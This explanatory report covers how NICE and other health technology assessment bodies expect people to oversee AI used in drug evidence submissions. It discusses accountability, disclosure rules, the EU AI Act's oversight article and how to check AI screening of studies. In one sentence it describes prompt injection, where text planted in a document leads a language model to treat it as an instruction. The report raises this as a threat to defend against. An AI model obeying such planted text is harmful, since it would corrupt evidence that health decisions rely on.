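# Human oversight of AI outputs in health technology assessment and drug development

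## The decisions between a clinical trial and a drug's price

Health technology assessment (HTA) is a structured judgement of a treatment's benefits, costs and wider effects, made to advise on whether a health system should pay for it. For a drug, it usually takes place after a company has tested the drug in patients and a regulator has allowed its sale or is about to. During or after the assessment, whoever pays for care agrees a price with the company. These steps rely on documents, some thousands of pages long, and companies, regulators and HTA bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search them, summarise them, do the calculations in them and draft new ones. Named people and organisations are still responsible for the conclusions. How well they can check the AI's work depends on what they are deciding.

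### From trial to price

A company planning a trial first sets an endpoint, the outcome used to judge the treatment, such as survival at two years or the size of a tumour on a scan. It runs the trial, analyses the data, and decides whether the results justify applying to sell the drug. The application goes to a regulator, which is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in the European Union and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the United Kingdom. Regulators judge the drug's safety, its efficacy and its quality, meaning whether the factory makes the same drug every time. They do not judge whether the drug is worth its price, which is left to an HTA body, where a country has one, and then to the payer.

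| Step | Who decides | Main document that records the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | The company | Clinical study report, then the application for approval |
| Approval | The FDA; the European Commission, on the EMA's advice; the MHRA | Approval letter (US) or marketing authorisation (EU and UK), with a published assessment |
| Assessment of value | An HTA body, such as NICE in England | Published guidance or an assessment report |
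| Price | The payer and the company | A pricing or commercial agreement, often confidential |

A drug can pass one step and fail the next on much the same evidence. Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, won MHRA approval in December 2025. On 9 September 2026 NICE declined to recommend it for the NHS, though that decision is still open to feedback. *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP* (Collins, 2026) attributes the refusal to price, because trials had shown almost complete protection. Collins writes for an HIV treatment charity and plainly thinks NICE was wrong, but the two decisions don't conflict, because the MHRA considered whether the injection works safely and NICE considered whether the NHS should buy it at the company's price.

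### How NICE appraises a drug

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is England's HTA body. NICE's *How we develop technology appraisal guidance* lists 11 steps. The company, an external assessment group and a committee do most of the work. Before they start, NICE writes a scope that defines the condition, the patients and the comparators, which are the current NHS treatments that the new drug might replace.

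The company then has 56 days to send its evidence submission, the file of clinical and economic evidence. The template in NICE's *Single technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies evaluation* (2015) has sections on the decision problem, clinical effectiveness and cost effectiveness, with the regulator's public assessment report as an appendix. The file normally comes with a cost-effectiveness model, a calculation in a spreadsheet or code that projects patients' costs and health under each treatment. NICE's *Developing the guidance* requires the company to provide the programming code and an executable model, so that others can change the inputs and see how the results change. The company's medical director, or an officer of similar rank, signs a statement that the company has disclosed all the trial data the scope calls for.

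NICE commissions an external assessment group, an independent academic team from one of seven university centres, to scrutinise the submission instead of validating it itself. The group and NICE's technical lead have 21 days to send the company questions, and the company has 14 days to answer. The group may alter the company's model and run its own analyses. It then writes a report, and the group, not NICE, is responsible for the report's content and quality. The company gets a copy to check for factual errors.

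The committee is independent too. Its members read the papers, question the company and the assessment group, and hear from clinicians and patients, mostly in public. Everyone except the committee and NICE's staff then leaves the room, and the members agree a recommendation, normally by consensus. The staff take no part in the decision. If the committee rejects the drug, or recommends it more narrowly than the company and the experts wanted, NICE normally publishes draft guidance, allows 28 days for comments and brings the committee back. The final draft guidance records how the committee read the evidence and which assumptions it preferred. Companies and other consultees can appeal against it. Once NICE issues guidance recommending a drug, regulations oblige the NHS to fund it, and the manual from NICE (2022) sets the usual deadline at three months.

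There are shortcuts. For simpler or lower-risk appraisals a subset of the committee can decide without a formal meeting.

NICE expects companies to pursue a commercial arrangement from the start of an appraisal, either a simple discount or a more complex agreement with NHS England, the payer. A company whose drug fails at the first meeting may get one chance to raise its discount, within seven days. Most of these discounts are secret, so the assessment group reruns the key analyses at the true prices in a confidential appendix. The public may learn only whether the result was above or below an acceptable level.

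### What counts as good value

NICE needs a common unit of health to compare a cancer drug with an asthma inhaler. It uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is equal to one year of life in full health. Analysts multiply each year by a quality-of-life weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Eight years at a weight of 0.75 make 6.0 QALYs, and seven years at 0.8 make 5.6.

Suppose those are the results for a new drug and an old one, and that treatment costs £30,000 with the new drug and £20,000 with the old. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

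ICER = (£30,000 − £20,000) / (6.0 − 5.6) = £10,000 / 0.4 = £25,000 per QALY gained

This ratio is sensitive to small errors because its denominator is small. If someone had misread a table and the old drug actually gave 5.7 QALYs, the gain would shrink to 0.3. Correcting that input, a change of less than 2%, would raise the ICER by a third, to about £33,300.

The weights are also open to argument, and changing them could affect access to a medicine even if its trial results stay the same. They come from questionnaires about patients' health, combined with values that members of the public place on different states of health. By August 2026 NICE had moved to a new version of its preferred questionnaire, with five levels of severity per question instead of three. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) warned on behalf of the drug industry's trade association that the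 change could restrict access to medicines that improve life without prolonging it.

NICE compares the ICER with a range of acceptable values. This range rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY gained on 1 April 2026, after the increase was confirmed on 1 December 2025, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*. The government decided on the increase. Ministers planned a limited power to set the core threshold by direction, as the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* explains, and NICE then updated its manual to match. The new range covers appraisals already under way, but NICE will not reopen old refusals because of the change. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines or new uses a year as a result, on top of around 70.

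NICE does not accept or reject a drug automatically on the basis of its ICER. The NHS budget is fixed, so money for a new drug comes out of other care. The right ceiling would be the point at which the health lost elsewhere equals the health gained, but NICE acknowledges that it lacks the data to find that point exactly, so it uses a range. Below £25,000, a decision normally rests on the cost-effectiveness estimate and whether the drug is an acceptable use of NHS resources. Above £25,000, the committee must explicitly consider how certain the ICER is, whether the QALY leaves out any benefits, and how the drug would affect health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case. (Highly specialised treatments for very rare diseases have a separate threshold that starts at £100,000.) Bean, Monteil and Hewitt note in *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness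 thresholds* that each committee may select its own acceptable ICER within the range.

The example drug is exactly at the lower end of the threshold range. At £25,000 per QALY, the extra £10,000 would buy 0.4 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, the same number the drug provides, so the drug adds nothing overall. With the same drug and evidence but a threshold of £35,000, the money would buy only 0.29 QALYs elsewhere, leaving a net gain of 0.11.

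### The European Union's split

NICE weighs clinical evidence and value for money in one procedure. The European Union (2021) separated the two in its HTA regulation. Member states now work together on the clinical questions, chiefly how well and how safely a drug works compared with existing treatments. Each state still handles the economic, ethical, organisational, social and legal questions itself.

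The shared part is the joint clinical assessment (JCA). It runs in parallel with the EMA's review, and under EU implementing rules a coordination group of the member states must endorse the report within 30 days of the Commission's decision to authorise the drug. The assessment has applied to new cancer drugs and advanced therapies since January 2025, and will extend to drugs for rare diseases from January 2028 and to all remaining medicines by 2030 (Malmenas, 2026, *Countdown to JCA*).

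Ojemda, a drug for a childhood brain tumour, was the first to complete an assessment under the EU HTA Regulation. The Commission granted it a conditional authorisation on 20 April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Conditional drug approval marks pivotal moment in new EU health assessments*. Ten days later the coordination group approved the clinical report. Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics (NCPE) had led the work, with Germany's IQWiG as co-assessor, according to NCPE's *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation* (2026). Barbuto (2026), in *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*, counted 18 assessments begun by late June, of which one was complete and three had stopped early. The sixth report, on an ovarian cancer treatment, had been published by 1 December, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026).

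National governments must take a joint European report into account, but it does not bind them, according to EUPATI's *Key elements of the HTA regulation*. They may add their own clinical analyses and a cost-effectiveness study, and they still decide on the drug's overall value, price and reimbursement. Two countries can therefore accept the same report and reach opposite conclusions about the drug. A mistake in the report, whether made by a person or a machine, could also affect many national decisions at once.

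### Where AI comes in

Generative AI is AI that produces text, code or other content on request. In this field it mostly means large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text. *Advancing the use of artificial intelligence in health technology assessment activities* (Trowman, Boysen and colleagues, 2026) lists its most common uses in HTA: writing search strings, screening abstracts, extracting data, combining trial results statistically, and building or adapting economic models.

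Such a system can produce a hallucination, fabricated content presented as fact. The standard example is a reference to a study that nobody ran, which can look just like a real reference.

The usual safeguard is human oversight, which means that a competent person can understand, check, correct or reject an AI output before anyone relies on it. NICE wants AI to augment people, not replace them, and under its *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) a company remains accountable for whatever it submits. The obvious threat to oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a reviewer who has seen 200 correct extractions may check the next one less carefully.

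What a check can achieve depends on the task, and three tasks run through the whole chain.

**Processing data** means finding, copying, sorting or calculating. These tasks have a right answer, such as whether a trial report gave median survival as 14.2 or 12.4 months, and a checker with the source document can find it. People want to automate this work because it is dull and there is a lot of it, and they may skimp on checking it for the same reasons.

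**Interpreting data** means working out what the results support. The trial of the example drug might have followed patients for two years, while the 6.0 QALYs depend on what happens over eight years, so somebody has to assume how long the benefit lasts. There is evidence to inform that assumption, but the answer can't be looked up, and two competent experts can disagree. A checker needs to see the reasoning and the alternatives, because there is little to check in a number alone.

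**Making a value judgement** means deciding what matters and how much, such as whether 0.4 of a QALY is worth £10,000 of NHS money, given what else the money could do, and whether it should count for more if the patients are poor. Data alone can't settle these questions. The decisions need to be legitimate as well as accurate, so it matters that the public can question a minister or a committee that gives its reasons, and that a losing company can appeal.

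HTA bodies and companies already set a limit on AI's role somewhere near this last task. Trowman and colleagues report on a January 2025 forum where 94 delegates from HTA agencies, payers, industry and patient groups discussed AI in assessment. The delegates accepted light oversight, such as a person checking a sample of outputs, where the risk is low. They also agreed that AI should not replace committee deliberations. They said less about the tasks between these two, and called for a working definition of levels of human oversight, which the field lacked.

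Keeping the committee human only partly protects the value judgement, because the three tasks depend on one another. Members who carefully debate a £25,000 ICER will not notice that the 5.6 should have been 5.7. Somebody has to check that figure against its source before it reaches them.

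## Who answers for AI-assisted evidence

Suppose an AI tool had misread the table and produced the incorrect figure of 5.6. The tool can't answer a committee's questions, and the firm that sold it takes no part in the appraisal. Accountability is the duty to justify a conclusion and bear the consequences if it is wrong, and HTA bodies have assigned that duty to whoever submits the evidence. How much this achieves depends on what else those bodies require, because a company can accept responsibility for a number that nobody there has looked at.

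### NICE's position statement

NICE published its position on AI in evidence in August 2024. The current text still has that date and the version number 1.0, but it cites work from 2025, so NICE has amended it since. The position applies to "submitting organisations", which NICE takes to include external assessment groups as well as manufacturers. An academic team that uses a language model to critique a company's evidence must therefore make the same declaration as the company.

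An organisation must first decide whether to use AI at all. NICE says AI should be used only where it has demonstrable value. If a more common and explainable method might be robust, NICE says the organisation should present that method first and the AI result as a supplement. A tool that sorts abstracts can be justified fairly easily, because it saves reading time and anyone can reread the abstracts to check it. A machine-learning forecast of survival is harder to justify if it differs from the standard curve and nobody can explain why.

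If the organisation goes ahead, the principle of augmentation applies, which NICE describes as having "a capable and informed human in the loop". NICE does not define "capable" or say how much of the output this person should look at. Its only example of applying the principle is careful technical and external validation, with the results included in the submission. The organisation must also declare that it used AI, explain why it chose the method, and report how the method was used, including what the humans did.

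The organisation also has several less prominent duties. It reports the risks it found and what it did about them, and checks that it has the right to put copyrighted papers into the tool. It provides evidence of its defences against tampering, such as prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a document so that a language model will treat it as an instruction. It should also talk to NICE about its plans beforehand.

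NICE is strictest about causal estimates, meaning estimates of how much better patients do on one treatment than they would have done on another. A randomised trial supplies these directly. Where no trial has compared the two drugs, analysts may use records of routine care, but they must then adjust for differences between the patients who got each drug. Machine learning can help choose which differences to adjust for. If it leaves out age, and doctors gave the new drug mostly to younger patients, analysts will mistake the benefit of being younger for an effect of the drug.

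NICE treats causal estimation as a higher-risk use because the results can be so influential. It wants analysts to rerun the estimate under different assumptions and compare it with results from other suitable methods and with the available clinical evidence. Ideally, they would also run simulations, following a plan fixed in advance and without looking at the real outcomes, to show that the method behaves properly in similar settings and that they have implemented it correctly. NICE wants these simulations done independently.

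Nearly all of these expectations are phrased as "should", and the statement sets no penalty for ignoring them. A committee can give less weight to an analysis it doesn't trust, which is the closest thing to a sanction. NICE has separately developed further considerations for generative AI in economic models.

### Canada and Germany

Canada's Drug Agency, in its *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adopted all of NICE's positions with small changes. The person or company using the AI stays accountable for the submission, as in England. The agency added ethical principles and Canadian law, and changed the condition for using AI. NICE looks for demonstrable value, while the equivalent Canadian passage allows AI only when the user has adequately mitigated the risks. The agency's summary also mentions value, so the difference is probably one of emphasis.

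In July 2026 the agency issued more detailed guidance on one task, turning free-text medical notes and other unstructured records into data that analysts can use. The agency does not want AI to replace established methods that already give reliable results, according to Smart & Biggar's *Canada's Drug Agency guidance document on use of AI methods*. Here, that usually means a person reading the notes. The guidance also comes closer than NICE to describing what the human should do. It calls for active oversight throughout the work instead of "cursory sign off" at the end, according to McCool's *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA*.

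Under that guidance, a company reports the model and its version, how it extracted the data and settled disagreements, what expertise the human annotators had, and how well the tool performed, including in different groups of patients. For a language model, it also reports the settings and the approach to prompting. The company also has to consider how extraction errors could affect the particular analysis, which is easy to skip but matters a great deal. A tool that misses one death in twenty does little harm to a comparison if the missed deaths are spread evenly between the treatment groups, but it could make a useless drug look effective if most of them were among patients who took the drug.

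Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) has been more reserved about AI. In a full systematic search, two people select the studies independently and resolve differences by discussion, according to IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025). The institute writes only that using AI for this step "cannot be ruled out in the future", and that anyone proposing a tool should demonstrate its suitability against international standards such as RAISE, guidance on responsible AI in evidence synthesis. IQWiG already uses validated machine-learning classifiers one step earlier, to identify randomised trials during the search.

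These rules govern IQWiG's own reviews, not what companies send it, so they are not a German equivalent of NICE's statement. But they set out a definite procedure, which "a human in the loop" does not. A second reader who hasn't seen the first reader's answer can't be swayed by it. If a person instead confirms a list of the AI's decisions, there are still two recorded opinions, but they are no longer independent. IQWiG itself relaxes the standard when time is short, as in its assessments of company dossiers, where one person may select the studies and another check the result.

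### From principles to tasks

The January 2025 forum that Trowman and colleagues describe reached conclusions much like NICE's, including that humans should not "switch off as the machines switch on". Delegates asked for oversight in proportion to risk, and compared disclosing AI use to how reviewers already report the databases they searched and the software they used. They also wanted benchmarks for specific tasks and published standards from HTA bodies for specific uses.

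The forum did not discuss AI-generated evidence, such as synthetic control groups, which analysts construct from data instead of recruiting patients. It therefore did not cover some of the uses of AI that most worry NICE.

In *Trust, validation, and accountability*, their reply to the forum's report, Fleurence and Chhatwal (2026) accept the principles and ask how to put them into practice. They propose validating each task separately. If a model screens abstracts, testers can compare its decisions with a reference set agreed by experts and count the relevant studies it missed. A drafted narrative summary can't be scored this way, so somebody has to judge it. Good results on screening would be little evidence that a model drafts well. Fleurence and Chhatwal add that good results have mostly come from settings where people gave the model explicit criteria, fixed fields to fill in and structured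 prompts. Attempts to automate a whole review, from question to conclusion, have had much less consistent results.

They also criticise people for using the phrase "human-in-the-loop" without making clear what the human is responsible for. In their view, the human should answer for the choice of method, the validation of the output and the final decision. Otherwise, reviewers rely on the model, organisations rely on the vendor, and nobody can tell who was supposed to catch a mistake. They want HTA bodies to define roles, the competence each role requires, and a way to escalate problems.

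Using AI also carries a legal risk because submissions contain unpublished trial data and confidential prices, and in many countries it is unclear whether uploading these to an outside company's AI tool counts as disclosure. Fleurence and Chhatwal therefore see HTA bodies' slow uptake as sensible. That seems right, since an assessment group that leaked a confidential discount while trying to work faster would struggle to justify the breach.

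### What ELEVATE-GenAI asks for

Fleurence and Chhatwal recommend *ELEVATE-GenAI*, a reporting guideline that Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues published in 2025 for a working group of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research. Chhatwal is also an author of the guideline, so their recommendation is not independent. NICE lists the guideline among the checklists that organisations should follow to reduce the risks of AI.

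The guideline covers health economics studies that use large language models and consists of ten domains and a checklist. The domains in the working draft, *The ELEVATE-AI LLMs Framework* (2025), included model characteristics, accuracy, comprehensiveness, fairness, reproducibility, fact verification, data governance, and calibration, or whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Authors also document where and how humans oversaw the work, how they verified the outputs, and how they resolved differences between a person's judgment and the model's output.

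A company that used a language model to copy 600 survival figures from 40 trial reports might follow the guideline by naming the model and version, and stating that two reviewers compared 200 of the figures with the original reports, found six errors and corrected them. Readers could then see that 400 figures went unchecked, estimate that about a dozen of those were wrong, and ask whether any of them were used in the cost-effectiveness model. If the company wrote only that "a reviewer checked all AI outputs", readers could not confirm or refute it.

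According to Fleurence and Chhatwal, early users of the guideline deal increasingly well with accuracy, reproducibility and factual verification, but less well with bias, calibration and data governance. As with any reporting guideline, a poor study can still comply if its authors describe its flaws clearly. *Are AI-Assisted Evidence Reviews HTA-Ready?* turned the checklist into a score for published cancer research, with three points for a domain that the authors reported clearly and two for an ambiguous one. A high score means that readers can see what the researchers did, but the AI tool might still have performed badly.

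### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into law, although the law probably won't reach most of the work in this field. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* applies to high-risk AI systems. A provider, the firm that develops such a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds safeguards into the system, specifies measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or does both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be in a position to:

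- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

NICE's statement settles who is accountable for a result, while Article 14 concerns whether the person overseeing the AI had the means to reject that result. Accountability and the means to reject a result can each exist without the other. For example, a medical director can sign for a figure that nobody can trace, and a user may never use a system's override button, even if it is well designed.

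Automation bias is hard to legislate on. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for it between providers and deployers as asymmetric, with providers required to enable awareness of the bias. Yet the deployer sets the deadlines and workload, which probably affect how carefully somebody reads as much as any on-screen warning does. Enforcement is also difficult because conventional compliance tests do not easily fit requirements of this kind, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but it is much less clear how they would establish that an analyst remained aware of a tendency to over-rely on the output.

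The Act requires separate confirmation by two competent people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and it allows exceptions even then. IQWiG's usual practice for selecting studies is stricter.

Most AI used to develop medicines appears to fall outside the Act's high-risk class, though the fullest argument for this comes from the drug industry's European federation, EFPIA, in its *Statement on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle*. The Act excludes AI that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and EFPIA reads this as covering tools for developing medicines. Even if regulators disagreed, EFPIA argues, most of these uses still wouldn't qualify as high-risk. The high-risk class covers AI in certain products already regulated under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of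 sensitive purposes, such as biometric identification. A program that screens abstracts or drafts a chapter of a submission doesn't obviously belong in either group.

The argument from the high-risk definition looks stronger than the one from the research exemption. A general-purpose chatbot was not built solely for research, and a document arguing that a health system should pay for a drug does not closely resemble research and development. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that a related exemption, for testing AI before it goes on the market, does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the recital explaining both exemptions is not binding. EFPIA itself asks regulators to clarify the scope of the research exemption in *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle*, which suggests that the scope is unsettled.

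In any case, the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems on the list of sensitive purposes now have until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, and AI in safety-regulated products has until 2 August 2028. For now, the rules that matter to a company are those of the HTA bodies when it prepares a submission, and those of the FDA and the EMA when it seeks a drug's approval.

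### What people disclose in practice

Two studies presented at ISPOR's European conference in November 2026 looked for reported AI use in NICE's documents. In *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in NICE Clinical Guidelines*, Olewinska, Benayed and colleagues searched documents published between January 2023 and 25 May 2026 and included 29 clinical guidelines, which NICE itself issues to advise on how to treat a condition. All 29 reported using EPPI-Reviewer, a program for managing literature reviews that has optional AI functions. Twenty-one did not report whether anybody had switched those functions on.

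The other eight reported on priority screening, in which the software moves the abstracts most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. Seven had used it and one had not. The proportion may be lower among the 21 that didn't report on it, because people may be more inclined to mention a feature when they have used it. The study also includes guidelines from well before NICE published its statement, so a failure to report is not necessarily a breach. Still, readers of most of these guidelines can't tell whether software influenced the order in which people read the evidence, or possibly what they left unread.

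Olewinska and colleagues also examined eight technology appraisals. The five published ones described what the AI was used for, such as screening literature or extracting data, but said little about how it was validated or how well it performed. The three still under development all reported human verification, comparisons with human reviewers, performance figures and limitations. The researchers decline to infer a trend, although fuller reporting is what one would hope to see as the rules become established. Three is a very small number, and different documents were available for the two groups.

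Company submissions for cancer drugs show even less AI use. Yap, Awasthi and colleagues, in *Infrequent and Limited to Literature Reviews*, identified 191 submissions that NICE published between January 2022 and December 2025, and obtained committee papers for 142 of them. An AI agent first searched the papers for relevant terms and flagged 49 submissions. Human reviewers confirmed AI use in only five of the 142, or 3.5%. The researchers needed this human check because a paper can contain AI-related terms even when nobody used AI to prepare the evidence.

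All five submissions involved literature reviews. Two described AI or language-processing methods, and three named a review platform with AI features. None gave much detail on what the AI had done. Another submission stated explicitly that the company had not used AI, which is useful to know and takes only one sentence to report.

Both studies measure only reported use of AI, so they can't separate low use from low disclosure. A keyword search finds AI only where someone has written about it, which means 3.5% is best read as a minimum. The true figure may well be higher, because Trowman and colleagues report that drug and device companies are beginning to use generative AI to write and adapt their submissions, and none of the five confirmed cases involved such use. But use may also have been low, since companies wrote many of the cancer submissions published by the end of 2025 when the tools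 were much weaker.

### Whether anyone checked

Naming an accountable party does not ensure that anyone checked the work. That party bears the consequences of an error only if somebody finds it, and a company has more reason to look for mistakes that make its drug look worse than for ones that make it look better, such as the wrong 5.6. The person who signs for the submission may also be several steps away from the work, with a consultancy and a software vendor in between.

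Disclosure supplements accountability by letting others check the work. An assessment group that knows a company used AI to extract its data can use its 21 days for questions to ask which figures a person compared with the source. In a small example from the appraisals that Olewinska and colleagues reviewed, one assessment group questioned the use of unsupervised machine learning to define the health states in an economic model. An algorithm had sorted patients into groups without anyone specifying which groups mattered clinically. The assessment group could raise this only because it knew about the method.

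But the reply depends on how much people disclose, and in all five cancer submissions the companies provided little information on how they applied the AI. The assessment groups nevertheless commented favourably, describing the methods as robust and appropriate. They may have been judging the literature review as a whole, and may well have been right about it, but they could not have examined the AI's part in any depth from what the companies had written. Their comments do at least suggest that companies have little to fear from disclosing their use of AI.

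DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objects that disclosure can go too far. It wants EU lawmakers to avoid broad duties to disclose AI in clinical trials where the use poses no risk to patients and has no great regulatory impact. The objection has some merit, because an assessor given a list of every spell-checker and translation tool will soon stop reading it. But the company would decide which uses were unimportant before anyone outside had seen them. NICE has no such exemption and expects a declaration whenever an organisation uses AI. Requiring a short declaration for minor uses and a detailed one for anything that supplies a number to the economic model would address most of the objection. The assessment group could then pick 30 of those numbers itself and trace them back to the trial reports.

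## Checking AI that selects and extracts published studies

An assessment group can catch copying errors by tracing 30 numbers back to their trial reports, but this check won't reveal a trial that is missing from the submission. Companies look for trials through a systematic review, which tries to find and combine every study that bears on a question, using a method that other people could repeat. Language models can now do much of that work. The checks an expert can usefully make depend on whether the model is choosing studies or copying data from them.

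### The steps of a systematic review

Reviewers normally work through seven steps:

1. Question: they define the patients, treatments, comparators, outcomes and types of study that count.
2. Search: they turn the question into search terms and run them in several databases. They keep the terms broad, so most of the results are irrelevant.
3. Title and abstract screening: they discard the records that plainly don't fit.
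4. Full-text screening: they read the remaining papers in full and record why they exclude each one that fails.
5. Data extraction: they copy results and study details into a standard table.
6. Bias assessment: they judge whether flaws in each study could have distorted its result.
7. Synthesis: they combine the results. If the trials are similar enough, they do this by meta-analysis, a weighted average of the trials' results.

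IQWiG usually has two people select studies independently, and having two people work independently is also the traditional standard for data extraction and bias assessment. Cochrane, known for its reviews of health treatments, makes this mandatory for extracting outcome data and highly desirable for study characteristics. In *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner (2024) also describes a cheaper arrangement in which one person extracts the data and another verifies them.

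Reviewers work in pairs because people miss things. A person who screens abstracts alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to the *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), written for Cochrane and three other organisations that publish reviews. If two screeners each missed 13% of relevant studies and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same study less than 2% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since a badly written abstract can mislead both screeners. People also make mistakes when extracting data. Up to half of the data items they extract contain errors, depending on the topic and their experience, according to *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025).

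### Where AI enters

AI can do four jobs in this process, and they leave people with very different amounts to read.

Ranking software, such as the software used for priority screening in NICE guidelines, learns from reviewers' decisions which records to put first. Reviewers who still read the whole list won't miss a record because of its ranking, but they save little work because the saving comes from stopping early.

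When AI acts as a second reviewer, only one person has to judge every record alongside it, and people settle the disagreements. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) tried a more cautious approach with full-text orthopaedics papers, keeping both human reviewers and adding GPT-5.

AI can also screen alone, so that people read only the records it keeps. It can extract data into a table for a person to check against the papers. NICE regards extraction as a less established use than screening, though cancer submissions to NICE have rarely reported using AI for either.

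### What a check of the AI's selections can find

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records that a screener keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records it discards. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and an AI tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens them alone.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes on | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
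| AI discards | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 9% of the abstracts the tool passes on are relevant, a figure known as its precision, but reviewers now have 1,085 abstracts to read instead of 10,000. They tend to accept this trade because, as *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* explains, they generally consider it worse to exclude a relevant article than to include an irrelevant one. Reviewers will remove irrelevant articles at the next step, but nobody will go back for relevant ones the tool has excluded.

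Reading the tool's output is the most obvious check, but it does not reveal the studies the tool missed. An expert who reads all 1,085 records without error will remove the 990 irrelevant ones, but the review will still lack five studies. If one of those is a large trial in which the drug did badly, the meta-analysis will make the drug look better than it is, and so may any later work the company bases on it.

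To find the five missed studies, someone has to read the records the AI rejected. If a reviewer reads a random sample of 500, each missed study has a 94.4% chance of falling outside the sample. The chance that the reviewer finds none of the five is therefore 0.944⁵, or about 75%.

Finding no relevant studies in a sample of the discards rules out a disastrous failure. But at 95% confidence, the tool could still have missed up to about 50 studies, and missing 50 would put its sensitivity at roughly 65%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five missed studies, the reviewer would have to read about 4,000 discards.

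A more efficient test uses studies that the team already knows are relevant. A team could take 20 trials from earlier reviews, mix them into the pile and count how many the tool keeps. If it keeps all 20, its sensitivity for studies like those is at least 86%, at the same level of confidence. However, well-known trials may have clearer abstracts than obscure ones, so the test may be too easy.

Using the AI as a second reviewer avoids most of this difficulty, although a person still has to read all 10,000 records. If the person misses 13 of the 100 relevant studies, the AI misses five, and their errors are unrelated, together they will miss fewer than one on average.

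Ranking requires a stopping rule, which sets out when people may stop reading. A simple rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant records, say 200, but such a run is weak evidence that no relevant studies remain. If five relevant studies were scattered at random among 8,915 unread records, the next 200 would contain none of them 89% of the time. A better rule sets a target, such as finding 95% of the relevant studies, and has people continue until a random sample of the unread records makes it unlikely that they have missed the target. The sample has to be large because a small one could easily contain none of the few relevant studies that remain. The team should choose the rule before screening starts, because people tired of reading abstracts will find reasons to stop.

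### How well the tools perform

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers doing the same work on material from published reviews.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) used six ongoing reviews to compare the usual human extraction with a process in which the language model Claude extracted the data and a person verified it.

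In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) used the AI features of Nested Knowledge, a commercial platform, to repeat a human-only review of the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer. The drug company Astellas sponsored the work. Of the three studies, this one deals with evidence most like that used in economic models.

| Study and task | What counted as the truth | With AI | People alone |
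|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues: screening 32,357 records | The original reviewers' decisions after reading full texts | 96.7% sensitivity | 81.7% sensitivity |
| Cao and colleagues: extracting 4,495 data points | Blinded adjudication | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| Gartlehner and colleagues: extracting 9,341 data points | A reference standard, with blinded adjudicators | 91.0% accuracy, after human verification | 89.0% accuracy |
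| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues: screening 1,307 abstracts | The human-only review | 82–87% sensitivity | Assumed correct |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues: extracting data | The human-only review, with a senior reviewer settling disagreements | 72.9% accuracy | Assumed correct |

The otto-SR system kept far more relevant records than the researchers did, and discarded nearly the same share of irrelevant ones. Results vary more in other studies. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six older models on 23 Cochrane reviews. Sensitivity ranged from 76% to 100% with the best combinations of model and prompt. Precision on realistic search results was between 0.4% and 10%, because few of the records were relevant.

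*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on five reviews, one of them a review of economic evaluations. At the abstract stage, two models found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while the third found between 77% and 89%. Two of the reviews had only 20 and 24 eligible studies, so each missed study lowered the score by four or five percentage points. A published average is therefore a poor guide to how well a tool will perform on the next review.

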